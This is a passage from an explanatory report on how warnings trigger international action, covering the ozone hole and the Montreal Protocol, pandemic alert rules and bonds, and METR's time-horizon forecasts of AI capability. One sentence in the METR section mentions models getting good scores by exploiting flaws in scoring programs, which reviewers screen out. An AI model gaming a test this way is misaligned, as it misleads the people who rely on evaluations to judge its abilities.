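|---|---|
| October 1984 | Farman's group detects the 40% loss |
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | *Nature* publishes Farman's paper |
| August 1985 | NASA shows satellite images of the hole |
| August–September 1987 | Research aircraft fly into the hole |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | An international panel attributes the hole mainly to man-made chlorine |

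The models had left out chemical reactions on cloud particles. In winter, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air over Antarctica, and thin clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on their surfaces turn harmless chlorine compounds into forms that spring sunlight breaks apart, and the freed chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. A globally averaged model without these clouds could not have produced a hole, even with accurate reaction speeds. The Academy's range therefore covered only errors in the chemistry that modellers knew about.

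In 1985 scientists did not yet agree on what caused the ozone hole. Some blamed chlorine, others a change in the winds that brought up air poor in ozone, and others the solar cycle. These theories led to different predictions, so in 1987 NASA sent aircraft from southern Chile to test them. As the planes entered the hole, chlorine monoxide (the ClO in Molina and Rowland's cycle) rose to more than a hundred times its normal level, and by mid-September ozone fell almost exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. One of the clearest records of this comes from the flight on 16 September, the day governments adopted the Protocol in Montreal.

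The panel that reported in March 1988 also re-examined a second warning from 1985, a satellite record of large ozone losses worldwide. Much of the apparent decline came from the satellite's instrument wearing out, but ground stations showed a real loss of about 2% to 3% between 1969 and 1986 over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Parts of the world had already lost about as much ozone as the Academy's 1984 report had forecast for the eventual global average, so that forecast now looked too low.

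### Whether the hole produced the treaty

The AI governance analysts who proposed the five conditions for an agreement treat the ozone hole as a warning shot that made a treaty urgent. But Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in his history of the talks that the delegates did not discuss the hole and relied on the global models. They had good reason to leave it out, because if winds had turned out to be the cause, a treaty based on the hole would have lost its justification.

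The timing partly supports Benedick. At the Vienna conference, before Farman's paper appeared, governments had already asked UNEP to restart talks on CFC limits and aim for a protocol in 1987. Over those two years, CFC use was also growing again, whereas the reassuring forecasts had assumed constant emissions. A lawsuit by an environmental group was also pushing the US government towards regulating CFCs on its own.

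Still, delegates and their voters knew about the ozone hole even though it was kept off the agenda. Governments that had failed to agree on any limit in 1985 agreed on a 50% cut in 1987, and the hole was by far the most dramatic news in between. At most, the record suggests that the hole probably made a deal easier or stronger, but that a negotiation was coming anyway. The hole's effect after 1987 is much easier to see, because by then scientists knew its cause and delegates could openly use it in their arguments.

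### What changed the companies' minds

DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had promised in the 1970s to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they endangered health. This was an early if-then commitment, but DuPont remained the judge of the evidence. It opposed further regulation for years and cut back its search for substitutes around 1980. In September 1986, the company and the main American industry group announced their support for international limits on CFC growth, probably in part because they expected regulation at home and wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

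In 1986, DuPont had promising substitutes for CFCs, but it expected to need several years and the prospect of a market before it could sell them on a large scale. In 1989, two years after governments adopted the Protocol, fifteen CFC producers were still paying for a joint study of whether the alternatives were environmentally acceptable. The popular explanation that DuPont had already developed profitable substitutes therefore oversimplifies the order of events. The treaty depended on some prospect of substitutes, and it then gave companies a reason to finish developing them.

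Scientific evidence seems to have mattered too. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three US senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. The international panel reported on 15 March, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The company also stood to gain from a market for new chemicals, but it already had that incentive on 4 March.

### How the treaty absorbs new forecasts

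The original Protocol froze the consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and then cut it by 20% from 1993 and by 50% from 1998. It also froze three halons, chemicals used in fire extinguishers. To compare substances, the parties multiply the weight of each by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage it does per kilogram relative to a standard CFC:

controlled amount = sum of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)

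The Montreal Protocol weights each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, measured relative to CFC-11. One tonne of halon-1301, the most destructive halon it covers, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. The limits apply to the weighted total for each group of chemicals, so a government can choose which chemicals within a group to cut. When scientists revise a potential, the parties can change the number without amending the treaty.

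A 50% cut would probably not have stopped CFCs from accumulating, according to the formula for a gas with a hundred-year lifetime. The science was not settled, so the negotiators provided for revisions in the text. The parties must review the limits at least every four years, using assessments from expert panels. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) says no previous scientific issue had a standing arrangement like this.

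If an assessment shows that the limits are too weak, the parties can tighten them through an adjustment. They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. Since 1992 that majority has had to include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. An adjustment normally takes effect six months after formal notification. It binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments.

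This procedure applies only to substances the protocol already controls. Adding a new group requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they warm the climate. 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

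The Protocol also gave countries reasons to join. It bans trade with countries outside it in the controlled chemicals and some products that contain them, unless the outside country can show that it meets the same limits. Each new member shrinks the market open to countries outside, so staying out becomes more expensive. The threshold game had no such penalty. Every country eventually joined, so governments rarely needed to use the ban, and it is hard to tell how much the threat of it contributed to the Protocol's success.

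The other provision gave poorer countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person ten extra years to comply. China and India, whose large populations were about to buy refrigerators, still stayed out. They joined after the parties decided in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer countries' agreed extra costs. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties gave the fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years.

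### From an assessment to a new limit

The first assessment under the Protocol appeared in 1989. By then the stratosphere held about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, compared with about 2 before the hole appeared. Its scientists calculated that this amount would at least double in the following century even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits. To restore the Antarctic ozone layer, the world would have to eliminate CFCs, halons and two other chlorine compounds.

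The assessment let negotiators aim for a level of chlorine in the atmosphere, which was a better target than a predicted percentage of ozone loss. Chlorine levels depend mainly on emissions and how long the emitted gases last, which scientists knew fairly well, so the target no longer changed whenever a laboratory revised a reaction speed. Scientists had also observed the link between chlorine and the ozone hole rather than forecast it. However, they had found the dangerous level only after the atmosphere had passed it.

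In London in June 1990, the parties replaced the 50% cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000. They made this change by adjustment, and it took effect in March 1991. Controls on the two additional compounds required an amendment, which had to be ratified first and took effect in August 1992. Another assessment in 1991 led the parties to move the CFC deadline for richer countries from 2000 to 1996.

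### How the ozone layer is recovering

The latest assessment published in full, from 2022, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

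Single years are a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026), and its ozone deficit was more than a quarter below the 1990 to 2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and reports that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger at 2000 chlorine levels. Someone who saw only these two years might have thought in 2025 that the problem was nearly over and in 2026 that the treaty was failing.

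A more serious warning concerns the Protocol's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as feedstock for other products. Negotiators exempted them because they expected only about 0.5% to leak and use to decline. Instead, use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), and leakage is now about 3.6%. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that leaks at this rate could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). The parties have a procedure for acting on such a finding, but they must still agree to use it.

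### Why the case is unusual

A small number of companies made nearly all CFCs, so governments could control the supply without regulating everyone who owned a refrigerator. For most buyers, CFCs were also a minor part of the cost of the products that used them. Replacing fossil fuels means changing far more of the economy, and fossil fuel producers have more to lose.

CFCs are also easy to monitor. They have essentially no natural source, so air samples show how much the world is emitting regardless of what governments report. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Monitoring still has gaps, however. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed a persistent mismatch between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, but could not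 agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations. Proposed AI treaties cannot rely on any measurement as direct as an air sample.

The Kigali Amendment is the closest thing to a second test of the Montreal Protocol, because it uses the same institutions against a different danger. The Ozone Secretariat reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. But HFCs, like CFCs, are industrial gases with substitutes for many uses, and many of the same companies make them. Their decline is evidence that the Protocol's procedures can work more than once under favourable conditions, but it is a poor guide to how they would work under less favourable ones.

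## How pandemic warnings trigger international obligations

An infectious disease can cross the world in days, so governments have much less time to act on a warning about an epidemic than they had with the ozone layer. The International Health Regulations, which the World Health Organization (WHO) administers, set binding rules for reporting and responding to outbreaks. Governments had been negotiating a new version for about a decade when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) spread from China in 2003. The epidemic sped up the negotiations, and governments agreed on the new version in 2005. It took effect in 2007.

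### Four questions and a 24-hour deadline

Each government has to test outbreaks on its own territory against four questions, which WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out in their current form:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
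4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of its assessment. A single case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza requires notification without this test.

The first pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, show how little evidence the test requires. *How an outbreak became a pandemic*, by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response (2021), which reviewed the Covid-19 response, describes what doctors and officials knew at the time.

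| Question | Evidence by the first days of January 2020 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Serious? | Patients did not respond to the usual treatments | Yes |
| Unusual? | Doctors did not recognise the cause | Yes |
| International spread? | Many patients had no link to the suspected market, so people might be infecting one another | Probably |
| Restrictions? | Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced that they would screen travellers | Probably |

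The first two answers were enough to require notification, before anyone had shown that the virus spread between people. Governments must notify within 24 hours, which is a more precise duty than the one they accepted after Chernobyl, which has no deadline in hours. But the 24 hours start only when the government has assessed the event, and it has up to 48 hours to assess an urgent report. Both deadlines are useful only if the local clinic recognises that something is wrong.

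The WHO can also act on news reports and other unofficial sources. It must then ask the government concerned to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. The WHO learned of the Wuhan cases from a public bulletin and news reports on 31 December 2019.

The WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. Before deciding, the Director-General consults the affected state and an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The state can argue its case but has no veto.

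Two positive answers to the four questions create a binding duty to report. The declaration has much less legal effect. The Director-General issues recommendations on matters such as testing and travel, but these are explicitly non-binding and expire after three months unless renewed.

### How long the alarm took

The two best-studied tests of this system are the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people, and Covid-19.

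| | Ebola | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest known cases | December 2013 | December 2019 |
| Authorities announce an outbreak | 23 March 2014 | 30 December 2019 |
| WHO declares an emergency | 8 August 2014 | 30 January 2020 |
| Large-scale action begins | Mid-September 2014 | March 2020 in many countries |
| From announcement to declaration | 138 days | 31 days |
| From declaration to large-scale action | About 6 weeks | About 6 weeks |

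For Ebola, "large-scale action" means the American promise of 3,000 troops and the creation of a United Nations mission on 19 September. *Between Securitisation and Neglect* describes both. Aid workers had already been treating patients for months.

Between 30 January and 4 February 2020, reported Covid-19 cases outside China rose from 98 to 176, doubling about every six days. At that rate, an outbreak becomes 128 times as large in six weeks. The rate is a rough estimate because the number of reported cases also depends on how many people doctors test.

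### Where the delays came from

The Ebola outbreak in Guinea went undetected for more than three months. A two-year-old boy in a remote village fell ill in early December 2013, and by the time scientists identified the virus, there had been 49 cases and 29 deaths (Kuppalli, 2024, *Ebola*). Nobody knew there was an Ebola outbreak to report, so a stricter reporting deadline would not have helped. The Regulations require every state to build the capacity to detect outbreaks, but in November 2014 only 64 states said they had done so. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not told the WHO their status. Detection was much faster in Wuhan, where a laboratory had sequenced almost the whole genome of the new coronavirus by 2 January 2020.

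Reporting was slow in both outbreaks. Some West African authorities at first denied having cases or played down the outbreak's extent. In China, researchers published a draft genome only on 11 January, and officials did not publicly confirm that people were infecting one another until 20 January. The Independent Panel concluded that information about the cases had not been available quickly enough.

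The longest delay in the Ebola response was in declaring an emergency. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel (2015), which the WHO set up to review its own performance, found that experienced staff had sent warnings from the field, but these either did not reach senior leaders or did not persuade them. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières publicly called the outbreak "out of control" on 21 June 2014, seven weeks before the declaration. WHO leaders were reluctant to challenge the governments concerned or damage their economies. Critics had also attacked the WHO for declaring an emergency over the 2009 H1N1 influenza, and the panel lists this among the causes of the delay. Criticism of one alleged false alarm thus seems to have made a later delay more likely. *The Ebola outbreak, 2013–2016* reports that all four independent reviews of the epidemic partly blamed the WHO's slowness.

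Waiting also looked reasonable because earlier Ebola outbreaks had been small and contained. But they were a poor comparison for this one, which had reached cities and crossed borders.

The delay in declaring Covid-19 an emergency was short. The Emergency Committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the Director-General declared an emergency a week later. The outbreak probably met the criteria by 22 January, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). Declaring an emergency that day would have gained about eight days, but many governments waited until March to take concerted action even after the declaration.

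The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". On 30 January the Emergency Committee had said countries could still stop the virus with strong measures to find cases, isolate patients and trace contacts. According to the Panel, most governments did too little, partly because they did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and partly because waiting seemed cheaper than acting. The cost-loss rule helps explain the second reason, since the cost of acting was immediate and visible while the loss was still uncertain. But when an epidemic doubles every six days, the precaution also becomes more expensive the longer a government waits.

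Countries that acted early did better in the Independent Panel's comparison of 28 national responses. The reviewers chose countries partly by their death tolls and could then look for differences that fitted the results, which weakens the comparison. Still, many of the successful governments had experience of SARS or a similar epidemic, which could plausibly explain why they responded more strongly to the same warning. Official preparedness scores did not predict which countries would contain the virus.

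The WHO began calling Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March, alarmed by the spread and by governments' inaction. The word had no legal meaning in the Regulations at the time, but many governments acted only after hearing it. Hospitals in some of their countries were also filling with patients by then, so it is hard to tell how much the word contributed.

### Why governments withhold reports

A government that reports an outbreak may lose trade and tourism before it receives any help. During the Ebola epidemic, more than 40 countries imposed restrictions that went beyond the WHO's advice. These restrictions hurt the affected economies and made it harder for medical staff and supplies to arrive.

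Suppose a country detects an outbreak that has a 5% chance of becoming severe, and that early foreign help would save the country $2 billion in that case. Reporting the outbreak is therefore worth $100 million to the country on average. If other countries would respond to the report with restrictions that cost it $300 million, a government that considers only its own economy has a reason to stay silent, even if reporting would save the rest of the world much more.

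The Regulations try to reduce this burden by limiting what other states may do. Governments can go beyond the WHO's recommendations, but they must not restrict travel and trade more than necessary. Governments whose measures significantly disrupt travel or trade must explain their reasons to the WHO within 48 hours. The WHO can ask them to reconsider but can't force them to. Few of the countries that imposed extra restrictions over Ebola informed the WHO.

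The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel suggested insurance to compensate countries for economic losses after an outbreak, and asked for a study of sanctions on countries that impose unjustified restrictions. In the example above, a guaranteed payment of more than $200 million would make reporting worthwhile. Chatham House's *Ebola Report Misses Mark on International Health Regulations* (2015) objected to the sanctions. It described the limits on restrictions as part of a bargain that also gives states and the WHO duties before and during an outbreak. It argued that other states were unlikely to accept punishment for protecting themselves, since the affected countries and the WHO had failed in those duties.

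Staff shortages, as well as fear of losses, can hinder outbreak reporting. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, surveyed 56 field epidemiologists or trainees who worked in 19 countries and territories. Half said a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, a larger share than for any other barrier. Interviews with 16 of them also revealed worries about economic and reputational damage, including at local level. The sample was small and consisted of volunteers, and people who investigate outbreaks probably know more about staff shortages than about what ministers decide to conceal. But the finding suggests that compensation alone would not fix late reporting, because some local offices lack the staff to report promptly.

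Discouraging restrictions makes it safer for a country to report an outbreak, but it can also slow the response, because other countries may hesitate to protect themselves. The Independent Panel complained that the Regulations put more emphasis on what governments should not do than on what they should.

### Should there be more than one level of alarm?

Under the 2005 Regulations, an event either was or was not an international emergency. The Ebola Interim Assessment Panel recommended an intermediate level that would bring in outside help earlier. The cost-loss rule supports this recommendation because some precautions cost more than others. Sending a team of epidemiologists may be worthwhile at a 5% chance of a major epidemic, while closing airports may not be. With only one alarm, the Director-General has to raise it either too late for the cheap measures or too early for the expensive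 ones.

*Strengthening the Detection of and Early Response to Public Health Emergencies* instead proposes making a country's need for outside help a primary reason for declaring an emergency. The four-question test includes this need only as one sign that an event is serious. The change might well have sped up the Ebola declaration, because the epidemic quickly overwhelmed the region's health services. It would probably have made less difference to the Covid-19 declaration, because that outbreak began in a country with strong laboratories.

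An intermediate level would not solve the problem of February 2020 either. Governments that did little after the highest alarm available would have had even less reason to act on a lower one.

### The pandemic bonds

Another way to avoid a slow or political decision is to set numerical thresholds that trigger action automatically. After the Ebola epidemic, the World Bank created a fund to pay for outbreak responses in the world's poorest countries, and in 2017 it added insurance based partly on "pandemic bonds". Investors lent the Bank money and received interest. If an outbreak met certain conditions, the Bank would send some or all of their money to affected countries instead of repaying it.

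For a coronavirus, the conditions in the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) were:

- at least 250 cases in total, of which more than 20% were confirmed
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries
- at least 12 weeks since the start of the outbreak
- exponential growth in cases in the eligible countries, as measured by an independent company

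For the purposes of the contract, the Covid-19 outbreak began on 31 December 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on 24 March. The outbreak first met the growth condition on 31 March, but checking this required two weeks of data. On 17 April, the company reported that the outbreak had met every condition. This was 108 days after the start and 11 weeks after the WHO's declaration. On 27 April, the fund allocated the maximum payment for a coronavirus, $195.84 million, to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each. The last of the money reached the recipients by 30 September.

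The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the outbreak met the conditions for payment. For them, the payment came fairly early in the pandemic, but late for measures that might have kept the virus out.

The bonds also failed to pay during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2019, because the contract required 20 deaths in a second country and only a few people died in neighbouring Uganda. A separate part of the same fund, where a committee approved payments instead of a numerical trigger, provided $50 million for that outbreak.

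Critics blamed the delay on the use of investors' money. GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* quotes the economist Olga Jonas, who said that the designers had made payment less likely to attract buyers. The Center for Global Development, a research group in Washington, agreed that the bonds were a bad purchase, because the World Bank could easily have borne the risk itself. But it defended numerical triggers in general. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced a payment within hours because its trigger was based on the earthquake's magnitude, which instruments measure immediately. Epidemics are harder to model because their course depends on how people behave, which may be why the designers of the bonds waited for more evidence.

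The dates support the view that the delay came from the terms of this contract rather than from numerical triggers in general. China, which was eligible to borrow from the Bank, had reported 425 deaths by 4 February, so the outbreak had passed the 250-death threshold seven weeks before the waiting period ended. A shorter wait would have allowed an earlier payment, but also more payments for outbreaks that later faded, so investors would have demanded more interest. A contract could reduce this problem by paying a small amount at an early threshold and the rest at a later one. The World Bank instead let the insurance lapse in July 2020.

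### The amended Regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

Governments amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries on 19 September 2025. They created a second level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". To declare one, the Director-General must find that a communicable disease is already an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

1. It has spread widely within several states, or is at high risk of doing so.
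2. It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires rapid international action involving whole governments and societies.

The WHO Director-General can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full, because a high risk is enough to meet the first three criteria. Governments placed this new level above the existing alarm, the public health emergency of international concern, although the Ebola Interim Assessment Panel had asked for one below it. The change may prevent a repeat of the confusion over the word "pandemic" in 2020, but it does little for an outbreak that is still small. Another amendment is more useful at that stage because it specifically requires governments to assess clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, like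 the one in Wuhan, using the four questions that determine whether they must notify WHO.

The amended Regulations also set up a committee to help countries comply, but it cannot punish those that do not. Recommendations remain non-binding at both levels of alarm.

The Pandemic Agreement, which the WHO's member states adopted on 20 May 2025, would attach more definite consequences to a pandemic emergency declaration. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return receive fair access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Once the WHO declared a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production available to it, at least half of that as a donation. The prospect of these supplies would give countries a reason to share samples early.

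None of this is in force, because governments have not finished the annex setting out how the exchange would work. They missed their original target of May 2026. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they were still negotiating which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part. In November, Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes said the talks had made considerable progress on both parts of the exchange (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and it takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it.

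The United States rejected the amended Regulations in July 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026. Argentina has also announced its withdrawal. The American absence affects the response to a pandemic more than it affects the legal text. In 2014 Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency funding for Ebola, and American companies are among the main producers of the vaccines and treatments meant to be shared under the agreement.

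## Extrapolating the growth of AI capabilities

Some researchers forecast when AI models will reach a given capability by extrapolating the doubling time of their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had reached 27 hours by November 2026.

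### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first times people on the tasks, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours average to two hours. About four people usually try each task. But METR had no usable times for 29% of the 228 tasks in the set it adopted in January 2026 and relied on an expert's estimate for each, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

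Each AI model then attempts every task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the model got a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results. It relates the chance of success, p, to the task's human time in minutes, t:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

More capable models have a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is

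t = 2^(α/β)

A hypothetical model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2^6, or 64 minutes. The same curve gives it a 92% chance of success on four-minute tasks and an 8% chance on 17-hour tasks. For a success rate of at least 80%, tasks can be no longer than about 13 minutes.

A 64-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. AI models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among hour-long tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

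Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

### How the doubling time fell

| METR's estimate | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | about 7 months |
| January 2026, models since 2019 | 228 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
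| January 2026, models since 2023 | 228 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| January 2026, models since 2024 | 228 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | new set with longer tasks | 3.6 months |

In the January figures, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a line that starts in 2024 is more than twice as steep as one that starts in 2019, because horizons grew faster in the later years. Growth had therefore sped up well before November 2026, and METR has reported a doubling time shorter than 3.6 months.

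The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate. In January METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. This lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, by 35% and 57%, and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

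METR had to keep adding tasks because models were becoming too capable for the existing ones to measure. The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

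The best model in the January analysis, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Going from there to 27 hours in about a year takes 2.3 doublings, or one every five months. This comparison is rough because the tasks changed, but it is a reason to treat a doubling time of 3.6 months as a fast estimate rather than a central one.

### From 27 hours to a working month

If the horizon is now H and doubles every D months, the time it takes to reach a target is

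months = D × log₂(target ÷ H)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 6.2 times 27 hours and so takes 2.6 doublings.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

If AI capabilities grow at the new rate from November 2026, models would succeed at half of month-long software tasks by about September 2027. At the old rate, they would reach that point by about June 2028.

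An error in the estimate of today's 27-hour horizon has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If the true horizon is 2.3 times longer or shorter, the forecast moves by log₂ 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, which is about 4 months at the new rate. Models would then reach a working month in 5 to 14 months, and the date for a working year would shift by the same 4 months. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the forecast extends. The old and new rates give dates 9 months apart for a working month and 21 months apart for a working year.

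Higher reliability takes even longer to reach. In the invented example, the 80% horizon was a fifth of the 50% horizon. If that ratio holds, a model that completes month-long tasks 80% of the time arrives about eight months after one that completes them half the time.

Such forecasts have only a short track record. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Extrapolating the trend since 2019 gave somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 60% range from 15 to 40. After the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote in March that the forecast already felt much too conservative. But the November figure was 27 hours, close to the January median. The change of tasks makes this an imperfect test, but in this case the trend was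 a better guide than one noisy measurement.

### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

METR's calculation treats the human completion times as exactly known. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) dropped that assumption and reran the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's testers as a group were unusually fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because people who gave up would have needed longer than those who finished.

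The doubling time is more robust because the trend is fitted to the logarithm of the horizon, so multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error is different for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible error of this kind but lacks the data to test it. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, its times for long tasks are too short, and horizons are growing faster than it reports.

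METR accepts that the levels are fragile. In March it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, and some fell by as much as 20%. METR (2026) conceded that the results were becoming more sensitive to curve-fitting choices as models mastered most of the tasks. At the new rate, a 20% error moves a forecast by only about a month. METR also thinks that experienced staff would probably need less time than its human testers, who lack the background an employee would have for each task.

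Nguyen and Fithian question whether a tenfold increase in task length always means the same increase in difficulty. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. They don't dispute that growth is exponential. But from the release of GPT-4 in 2023 to early 2025, leading models were crossing this easy stretch, so some of the fast growth since 2023 may reflect the use of human time as the scale rather than faster improvement in the models. It is too early to know whether the stretch from 27 to 167 hours is easy or hard.

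Assuming that AI capabilities will keep growing exponentially is a modelling choice. METR found that exponential growth fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than linear or hyperbolic growth, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown since. However, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four reasonable models of the more recent data and finds that they fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts.

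### Work that a program cannot score

METR's tasks suit the way companies train AI. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when graded on overall quality instead of by an automatic check.

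For the November update, METR tested models on some tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's report on an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks, so their judgement may be improving even though it lags behind their coding.

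Companies' internal records are a more direct test, because they cover work that the staff needed done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports results for the company's AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out work in many steps. In October the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models. A 46% success rate suggests a horizon of roughly three hours for this work, a ninth of METR's figure of 27 hours. At the new growth rate, that horizon is about 11 months behind METR's.

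Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found a much larger gap at 80% success. Naam used the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, to estimate their horizons on METR's scale. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If both kinds of horizon grew at the new rate, a 33-fold gap would mean that the internal horizon lags the METR-scale horizon by about a year and a half. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply, which would mean that the lag is getting longer.

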